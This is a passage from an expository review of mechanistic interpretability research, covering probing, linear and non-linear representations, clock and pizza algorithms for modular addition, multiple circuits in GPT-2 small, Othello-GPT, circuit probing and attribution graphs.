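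Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, provide a more serious counterexample. Róbert Csordás and others trained them to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol as a vector whose direction identified the symbol and whose size encoded its place in the sequence. The researchers called these representations "onions". The same directions held the symbols for every place at once, so no rotation can separate the third symbol from the fourth.

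Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but researchers have mostly looked with linear methods and may have missed some. Conversely, a variable can appear to be stored non-linearly because researchers are probing for the wrong one. The first successful probes for the board in Othello-GPT were non-linear, and researchers had trained them to distinguish black pieces from white. Neel Nanda and others later found that linear probes worked well for distinguishing the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's.

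The hypothesis also combines two claims that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates: that a network stores features as directions, and that a linear operation can read them out. When there are more features than neurons, the directions have to overlap, and the paper proves that non-linear decoding can then achieve more than linear decoding. So a linear probe or map may not recover everything, even if the storage is linear.

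Evidence from interchange interventions can't easily settle any of this, because the experimenter has already chosen the kind of map. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used a different sort of evidence. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech, at 19 stages of training in two Pythia models. They then calculated the loss gradient, which shows how small changes in the activations would affect the model's prediction error. If a probe uses *k* directions out of *d*, a random choice of *k* directions would capture about *k*/*d* of the squared gradient. The researchers measured

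log₂(share captured by the probe's directions ÷ (*k*/*d*)).

With 16 directions out of 1,024, for example, the expected share is 1/64. If the probe's directions capture 1/16, the result is 2. The researchers subtracted the result for a control task to allow for memorised words. In the larger, billion-parameter model, the difference was positive in 90% of measurements from step 64 onwards, compared with 59% in the first 32 steps.

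This is evidence that the directions found by linear probes matter to the model's predictions more than chance would suggest, and it doesn't depend on fitting an alignment map. But it covers only subspaces that linear probes can find, so it can't rule out non-linear variables. It also doesn't show that the model uses those directions for the property that the probe predicts.

### Linear maps can invent variables too

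Even if networks encoded every variable linearly, linear maps might still give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions so that they look like a single variable. One direction distinguishes the inputs and the other changes the output, but the network never connects them.

Their first example is a false rule of English, under which a man takes a singular verb ("the man is") and a woman takes a plural one ("the woman are"). Suppose a model has a coordinate for gender, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. This coordinate has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is above 0. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly chooses "is" for both.

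We can also rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and swap only the component along the diagonal between the two original axes. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the swap adds 1 to both coordinates, giving (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". With the base and source reversed, the result is (0, −1.5) and the model outputs "is". In both cases the verb follows the gender of the source, as it would under the false rule, although gender does not affect the verb when the model runs normally.

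Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output strongly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found a map for the false rule in Pythia-1B. It was slightly more flexible than a rotation because it could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

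That rule is implausible, but the same method found a much more plausible variable in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model records whether it has to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64, which involves a carry, with the value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map found one, and swapping its values generally changed the answers as predicted.

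The researchers found that one direction in the two coordinates separated sums with a carry from sums without, while changing the values along a direction at right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by ten. They could also make the "carry" change the answer by other amounts, whereas a carry in ordinary addition always adds ten. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The small drop is not decisive, because other parts of the model might have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. But together the results make it hard to treat this variable as the model's own method of carrying.

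### What would justify a restriction?

Researchers who restrict the maps they allow need a reason other than the accuracy the restriction produces. They now often use linear maps and add further checks. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), for example, learned a linear subspace in language models and reported only how far it outperformed random subspaces and a simpler replacement of activations. It also tested whether the subspace carried over to other types of case and whether different subspaces controlled different abilities. An overfitted map would be unlikely to pass all of these tests, so passing them makes a particular result more credible, but it doesn't establish that linear maps were the right ones to search.

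The network's architecture could partly justify the choice of maps. An attention head computes its queries, keys and outputs from weighted sums of the residual stream, which is a reason to use linear maps for the variables it reads directly. This reason doesn't extend to every variable, because an MLP applies a non-linear step and several layers together can decode more complicated encodings. Circuit analysis is needed to find out which components read a given variable, and so which case applies. Claims about circuits would then depend on the choice of probes and maps, but would also help to determine which ones are appropriate.

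Researchers could also test a class of maps on networks whose algorithms they already know. The networks trained on three pairs of objects are a start, but training had placed their variables in fixed groups of neurons, which favours simple maps. A fairer set would include networks that store variables in circles, onions and other forms, along with unrelated directions that a map could wrongly join. If researchers could use one class of maps to find the true algorithm in all of these networks and reject rival algorithms that give the same answers, they would have a reason to trust that class on a language model before seeing its score.

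## How far does a representation determine the algorithm, or an algorithm the circuit?

If a network's representations determined its algorithm, researchers could use probing to find the representations, infer the algorithm from them, and have little need to trace circuits. If only one circuit could carry out a given algorithm, identifying the algorithm would also identify the circuit. Small networks are good for testing both possibilities because researchers can train hundreds of them on one task and compare the results.

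The most studied task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that a small transformer trained on this task placed the numbers on circles. Later researchers kept finding such circles, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity. But we may not be able to work out from the circles how the network adds the numbers.

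### Two ways to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two procedures that start from the same kind of circle. They are easiest to follow on a 12-hour dial, where neighbouring hours are 30 degrees apart.

The "clock" procedure, which Nanda and others had described, adds angles. Three o'clock is at 90 degrees and five o'clock at 150, which makes 240, or eight o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of each number (the cosine and sine of its angle), so it relies on the identities

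cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

This means multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle γ, by cos(α + β − γ), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all others.

The "pizza" procedure averages the two points instead, which gives the point halfway between them. For 3 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 4, at a distance of cos 30° = 0.87 from the centre. Doubling its angle from 120 degrees to 240 gives 8. The same steps work for 9 and 11, which also add up to 8 on the dial. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 10, exactly opposite 4, and doubling 300 degrees gives 600, which is 240 again. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. The doubling needs only absolute values, because |cos t|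 − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons that compute max(0, x) can produce absolute values easily. The score for each answer is roughly

|cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ),

which is the clock score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

For 3 + 5 the factor is 0.87, and both procedures point to 8. For 1 + 7 it is cos 90° = 0, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although they add up to 10, so a network that has only the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. The clock procedure can, because it adds the angles, and 30° plus 210° is 240°, the position of 8.

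Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still produce a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got them all right.

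### Telling the procedures apart

A probe on the input representations would have found almost perfect circles in both networks. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks with other measurements, including how a small change to each input's representation would affect an answer's score. The pizza procedure adds the inputs, so changing either one has the same effect. The clock procedure multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the effects of changing each input was 99.37% in the pizza network and 33.36% in the clock network.

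They also measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means distance accounts for all the variation, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

Probing after the attention step might also have worked. At that point, a clock network should hold the sum as a point on a circle, which a linear probe can read. A pizza network should hold only the midpoint, and no linear probe can recover the sum from that, because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. These intermediate representations would therefore narrow the choice of procedure, even though the input representations are consistent with both.

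A network's architecture largely determined which procedure it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and networks with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza. Some networks between these two designs may have used one procedure on some circles and the other on the rest. Even among one-layer transformers that learned to add perfectly, only 34% had circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

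A correct account of the algorithm can leave the circuit unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by testing every possible input. That showed what the MLP computes but not how its neurons compute it.

### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between clock and pizza in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, an hour on a 12-hour dial can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, the sum of 3 and 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves no remainder when divided by 4, and 8 is the only one of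 those hours that fits.

This exact method can't be used with 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found an approximate version, in which the neurons associated with each circle respond to a set of answers that are neighbours on that circle. Each set contains many candidates, but combining several sets identifies the right answer. They proved that the number of circles needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, and found the same trend in trained networks. When the dial had 66 numbers, the networks tended to use circles that corresponded to exact remainders.

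They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. (They also place the shared procedure at Marr's computational level, although it describes how the network adds and not just what it computes.) The comparison is reasonable, but the abstract procedure omits the distance between the inputs, so it can't be used to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. Explaining those errors still requires the finer distinction.

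Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that clock networks don't use the clock procedure. They took one of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the values of the neurons associated with one circle before the non-linear step. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as they would if the network had added the two inputs. They found similar patterns across hundreds of newly trained networks.

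Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two inputs side by side. These networks keep the two positions separate, so their representations form the surface of a doughnut instead of a disc. Adding the coordinates of the two inputs flattens the doughnut into the disc, so they propose that all these networks learn either the doughnut or its flattened version.

This is good evidence that the original clock account is too simple, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are the same. The new study itself reports a "very strong difference" between them on the gradient measure of Zhong and colleagues. In an appendix, the researchers explain that attention in the clock networks acts as a weak non-linearity, so some neurons already respond partly to the sum. That extra signal might be why a clock network with one circle stays accurate on nearly opposite numbers,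 which a pure disc would not explain. The networks probably vary by degrees, with "clock" and "pizza" as the two extremes.

### Keeping track of shuffles

The researchers who studied addition had to discover the pizza procedure before they could test for it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) instead lists several algorithms in advance and predicts what probing and patching would find for each.

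Their task is to follow a set of objects through a series of shuffles. Starting from ABC, for example, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. An arrangement's parity is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps needed to reach it. BCA took two swaps, so it is even. The researchers trained language models, mostly with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After each shuffle, the model had to give the current arrangement.

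They considered four algorithms. A sequential model applies one shuffle per layer. A parallel model computes the whole result in a fixed number of layers, which is known to be possible for three objects. An associative model combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so eight shuffles take three rounds. A parity-associative model computes the parity in a few early layers and the rest of the answer by the associative method.

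For the patching test, they took two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. They ran the model on one, restored the activations from the other for the first few positions at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed to the other sequence's answer. After one layer of an associative model, the second position holds the combined effect of the first two shuffles, and after two layers, the fourth position holds the combined effect of the first four, so the number of positions that must be restored should double with each layer.

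| Algorithm | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity | Positions to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Accuracy rises by equal steps | Rises in step or stays flat | One more per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Few at first, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Accuracy doubles with each layer | Rises in step or stays flat | Twice as many per layer |
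| Parity-associative | Accuracy rises exponentially | Perfect after a few layers | Twice as many per layer if the two answers have the same parity; otherwise the whole sequence, once the model has computed parity |

Li and colleagues found only associative and parity-associative models. Probing and patching always classified a model the same way, so either method alone could have sorted the models once the researchers knew what to look for. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed which kind of model resulted.

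Other evidence supported the division. In one parity-associative model, an attention head gave more attention to odd shuffles than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while the highest figure in the corresponding associative model was 3%. On long sequences, parity-associative models still got the parity right after they had begun to get the exact arrangement wrong, whereas associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

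Both kinds of model represent the correct arrangement in the last layer, so a probe on that layer alone could not identify the algorithm. The algorithm doesn't determine the representation either. A linear probe could read the parity from the final layer of some associative models but not others. Among the parity-associative models for three objects, the activations always grouped the six arrangements into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member, but the pairings varied from model to model.

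Li and colleagues warn that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. They ruled out the sequential and parallel algorithms as they had defined them, but an algorithm that nobody thought of could still produce the associative pattern.

### From one network to many circuits

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly.

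They first looked for circuits that gave the same answers as the whole network, and found many that did so without error. A given circuit could also have several interpretations, each assigning different logical steps to the same neurons. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. Each algorithm matched more than one set of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These were ordinary sets of neurons, so the result doesn't depend on training an alignment map flexible enough to match almost any algorithm.

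XOR may be unusually easy to explain in several ways because it has only four possible inputs. That gives only 16 pairs of base and source inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail, far fewer than real language tasks provide.

But larger models also contain many circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that can identify the indirect object, as in the mango sentence. They described the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another. They then used training to choose a small set of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero. To find a second circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

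The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model's total, and both produced the right name every time. They had 96 edges in common. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random selections of the same sizes would share only about 46. They also collected 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appeared in all 20.

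This result makes it hard to justify calling any one of these "the" circuit for the task. But counting edges probably exaggerates how different the circuits are. The 11 shared edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so most of the other edges in a typical circuit add little to the score. It is also unclear whether the circuits work independently in the intact model, as Chen and colleagues suggest they do. Removing the first circuit leaves all but 96 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, roughly chance. Either the shared edges are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

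### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 shared edges to three, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one late attention head, and from that head to the output. This circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model breaks the chain but lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model evidently doesn't depend on it. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, which is harder to explain.

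The late head is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The three edges carry no information about where it should attend, so it presumably attends about equally to all the earlier words. In the mango sentence, it would lower the score of "Kristi" twice and that of "Juana" once, leaving "Juana" ahead. If this is right, the circuit succeeds by penalising names according to how often they occur, rather than by the three-step procedure that Wang and colleagues found. A circuit can therefore do the task well in isolation without showing how the model normally does it.

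When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the whole task. But they then separated the sentences by the order of the names, and for each order they found successful circuits without those edges. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. Their result also supports the less radical conclusion that "indirect object identification" combines two tasks that GPT-2 small handles somewhat differently, which fits the two clusters that Franco, Rohr and colleagues found.

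The standard for success also affects how much the circuits overlap. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges under the looser standard and 34% under the stricter one. Some of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit therefore comes from using a loose standard.

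Chen and colleagues compared the circuits' edges and accuracy, but they didn't test which algorithm each circuit carries out. Their 20 circuits could all carry out the same algorithm in different ways, or they could carry out several algorithms.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two networks follow the same procedure without first knowing what that procedure is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

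To test this for networks A and B, they make a variant of A by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its procedure unchanged. They then check whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's, and repeat the test with the roles reversed. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into the other's. If each network is always more similar to its own variant, the score is 0. If each is more similar to its own variant only half the time, the score is 1, and the two networks count as equivalent.

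They tested the method on a task for which they had written six algorithms themselves. Given ten numbers, a network had to decide whether they were the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Four algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly, pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. Similarity between algorithms therefore seems to be a matter of degree, which may be a better way to think about clock and pizza networks too.

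Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia models of several sizes on the indirect object task. Average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two Pythia models showed some unexplained similarity to GPT-2. Earlier studies had also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Researchers might therefore be able to analyse a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

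The other experiments show two weaknesses in the method. It needs a circuit to start from, because it creates variants by changing what lies outside that circuit, and GPT-2 small has many candidate circuits. It also assumes that networks with the same procedure have linearly similar activations. The associative models of Li and colleagues would be a good test of this assumption, since only some of them encode parity linearly. If the method separated those models, it would be treating a difference in representation as a difference in procedure.

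### Is there one right algorithm?

Representations constrain algorithms much more than algorithms constrain circuits. The circular representations at the input were compatible with at least two ways to add, but probing for two variables at every layer was enough to distinguish the four algorithms for following shuffles. This was possible only because somebody had already worked out what each algorithm would look like, so probing didn't replace the study of procedures. An algorithm barely constrains which heads or edges carry it out. What a network represents and how it computes are therefore separate questions, and where it does so is arguably a third.

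Several explanations of one network need not conflict. "She travelled to work" and "she cycled to work" can both be true. Likewise, the remainder account of modular addition is compatible with a more detailed account of how the network combines the two inputs. A network that uses the clock procedure on one circle and the pizza procedure on another has an algorithm with two parts. A problem arises only when two equally detailed explanations attribute different steps to the same network and pass all the same tests, as the explanations of the XOR network do.

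Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could accept this if we want explanations only for prediction and control, since any explanation that works may then be good enough. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) would instead choose the most concise explanation that is sufficiently faithful to the model. They measure conciseness by the length of the shortest description, and require the explanation to be accurate about each component it describes as well as about the final output. The requirement about components is essential because, if getting 85% of the answers right were enough, the three-edge circuit would be hard to beat for brevity, even though breaking the chain barely affects the intact model. Two explanations may still be equally short, or which one is shorter may depend on the language we write them in.

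Looking for further tests would be better than choosing by length straight away. The circuits in GPT-2 small have so far been tested on whether they give the right answers, but the model's own answers are sometimes wrong. Researchers could run all 20 circuits on the sentences that the model gets wrong, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues did with the original circuit, and discard any circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's mistakes.

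Researchers could then replace the record of the repeated name's position in each surviving circuit, as Wang and colleagues did in the original circuit. If this has the same effect in all of them, the circuits are probably different implementations of one algorithm. If it has no effect in some, GPT-2 small contains more than one algorithm for the task, and researchers would have to intervene on the intact model to find out how much each algorithm contributes to the model's answer.

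## Does probing first and tracing circuits second give better explanations?

Probing for a variable before tracing the circuit that uses it could be good practice, even though causal abstraction doesn't require it. This order also roughly matches the field's history. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes researchers as asking first whether a network encodes a property, then which components cause a behaviour, and finally what algorithm connects the two. That history doesn't show that the order works better than any other. Othello-GPT is a useful test case because several groups have studied this one small network since 2022, in roughly that order.

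### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

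Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised the games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

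They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes got the error down to 1.7%, but never below 25% on the untrained network. This gap makes it unlikely that the non-linear probes had just learned the rules of Othello themselves, since the untrained network's activations also contain information about the moves.

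To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

The experiment showed that the network encodes the board and uses it to choose moves. It did not show how the network computes the board, and the non-linear probe was little help there because the probe was itself a small neural network.

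### A change of labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) went back to linear probes but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best linear probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained on colours and 98.7% for non-linear ones.

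Colours had been hard to read because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. To get colour from ownership, a probe has to take the exclusive-or of ownership and whose turn it is, and no linear classifier can compute an exclusive-or.

The new probes hardly improved the researchers' control over the network. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the older method. But a linear probe is much more useful for tracing circuits. The residual stream *x* is the sum of what each component has written to it, so the probe's reading can be split up in the same way:

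w · x = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + … + w · cₙ,

where each *c* is the output of one attention head or MLP, or the original representation of the move. Each term is then that component's contribution to a reading such as "A4 is empty". In general, a non-linear probe's reading can't be divided like this.

Nanda and colleagues used this to explain how the network detects empty squares. Once someone has played on a square, it never becomes empty again, so the network only has to record which moves have occurred. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier moves. Their output for a move points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. A probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rises from 76.8% at the start of the first layer to 98.9% at the end of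 its attention step.

They also found heads that attend only to one player's moves, so their attention alternates along the sequence. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such heads make up a large share of the network's heads and appear even in a single-layer transformer. This is evidence from the circuit that the network distinguishes "mine" from "yours". Someone who examined the attention heads first might have guessed the right labels before training any probe, so starting with probes may have delayed the discovery.

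### How the network works out who owns each disc

Othello-GPT can't update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that applies a much more local rule. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs before the move, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

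Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activation from the ownership of every square, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The trees were about as accurate when given probe readings instead of the true board.

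The researchers then tested the rules by ablation. A move to one square can be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row. They removed the neurons that responded to one of these patterns and measured how far the square's logit fell. It fell by 1.61 on average when the move was legal because of that pattern, and by 0.72 when it was legal because of the other. The neurons therefore do something like what the trees describe, but they aren't the whole mechanism, because even when the move depended on the targeted pattern, its probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in only 5.8% of cases.

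Anyone can calculate the board from the moves, so this work did not strictly need a probe, but it did need the right variables. If the trees had used black and white instead of "mine" and "theirs", most rules would have needed a separate version for each player.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues deleted the directions that the probes used at the end of layer 5 and trained new linear probes. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing among three labels. The layer is therefore unlikely to hold a second linear copy of the board, a possibility that often makes ablations hard to interpret.

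### What the board leaves unexplained

The probes and interventions suggest a simple two-step algorithm, in which the network works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the earliest layer at which the board was correct and the earliest at which the legal moves were correct. From about halfway through a game, the network often had the right list of legal moves before it had the complete board. This also happened when they required only the squares that made each move legal to be correct.

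Yet editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, leaving 0.11 errors per position, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits, including a simpler one for the end of the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. They also mention that the network may instead make a rough prediction early and refine it using the board.

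A stronger reason for caution comes from a different Othello-GPT, trained on real championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and others in which this network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. A network with a single record of the board should predict the same moves after both openings, so a probe's success at reading the board doesn't guarantee that the network follows the two-step algorithm.

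Cao and colleagues went back to probing the original network. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, because it trapped no discs, or because it was out of turn. Cao and colleagues left open whether the network uses any of this information. Research on Othello-GPT has moved back and forth between probing and circuit analysis, because each round of results gave researchers new variables to look for.

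### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, combined the search for a variable with the search for the parts that compute it. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and one attention or MLP block.
2. Freeze the network's weights and train a mask that keeps some of the block's neurons and switches off the rest. The training favours masks that give similar outputs for inputs with the same value of the variable and different outputs for inputs with different values. A penalty keeps the number of neurons small.
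3. Record the masked block's output for one example of each value, and classify new inputs by whichever recorded output theirs most resembles.
4. Restore the block, remove only the neurons in the mask, and measure what the network can no longer do.

Circuit probing uses a mask that can only keep or remove neurons already in the network. Unlike an ordinary probe, it has no weights of its own that could compute the variable. Choosing the mask is still a kind of training, though, so the method needs controls too.

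The clearest comparison comes from a small transformer that Lepori and colleagues trained to compute a² + b, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. This task requires a² but not b². Linear and non-linear probes still recovered b² with 100% accuracy, because a probe can calculate b² from b. Circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance was 50% because two numbers usually share each square, as 3 and 110 both give 9. A network that only identified b would match the recorded example when b was 3 but not when it was 110.

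The methods also gave different results for when the network learned a². Ordinary probes could decode it almost from the start of training. With circuit probing, accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The network didn't become nearly perfect on new sums until about epoch 17,500. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a circuit forming well before the network's behaviour improved.

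Removing the neurons found for b² also destroyed the network's performance, but the near-chance score in step 3 shows that those neurons don't compute b², even though they are important for something else. From the ablation alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network depended on b². In this experiment, researchers need the encoding result to interpret the ablation, although they could have obtained the two in either order.

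Ordinary probes can be accurate. When Lepori and colleagues trained a network on a² − b², which can also be computed as (a + b)(a − b), every kind of probe found the two squares and none found the sum or difference. Circuit probing had a greater advantage in a network trained on two tasks that shared one variable and each had another of their own. Removing the circuit for the first task's own variable reduced accuracy to 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other. Amnesic probing reduced accuracy to below 5% on both, so it couldn't reveal this partial separation.

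Lepori and colleagues then applied the method to grammar in GPT-2 small. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". The method found neurons whose output separated singular subjects from plural ones in most attention layers, so decoding alone would not have singled out a layer. Ablation pointed most clearly to the attention block in layer 6. Removing its circuit made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", even when the mask had been trained on sentences with one distracting noun and the model was tested on sentences with two. Removing the same number of other neurons did no harm.

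The method found no circuit for subject-verb agreement in the larger GPT-2 medium. Lepori and colleagues warn that a failure like this doesn't show that a model lacks the computation. They also can't yet replace one value of a variable with another, so they can show that a circuit is necessary but not that changing "singular" to "plural" inside it would change the verb.

### Features without labels

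Circuit probing can only test for a variable that researchers have already thought of. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025, start with unlabelled features. Researchers train a substitute for a model's MLPs that represents their activity with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then discard the weaker links and work out what the remaining features mean, mainly by looking at the texts that activate them most.

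This method still starts with representation, because links can't be traced until features have been found. But it uses no trained probe, and people name most of the variables only after the search has found them. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had earlier applied a similar method to Othello-GPT. It started from automatically discovered features and traced how attention heads combined an earlier record of part of the board with the latest change, though only for particular inputs.

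Lindsey and others, also at Anthropic, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and another rhyme, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the new line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that ended in "green".

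The researchers had expected that the model didn't plan its rhymes. A probe at the line break might have found the planned word, but only if someone had thought to look for it. The graph also showed the planned word affecting the words that led up to the rhyme, which a probe would not have shown.

Attribution graphs have serious limits. Lindsey and others reported gaining satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. The graph also describes a substitute model, which can work differently from the original, so researchers must test important links by intervening on the original, as Lindsey and others did with the rhymes.

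### When the circuit comes first

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small before they knew which variable it carried. They had already identified the S-Inhibition Heads when they discovered that these heads mainly pass on a position.

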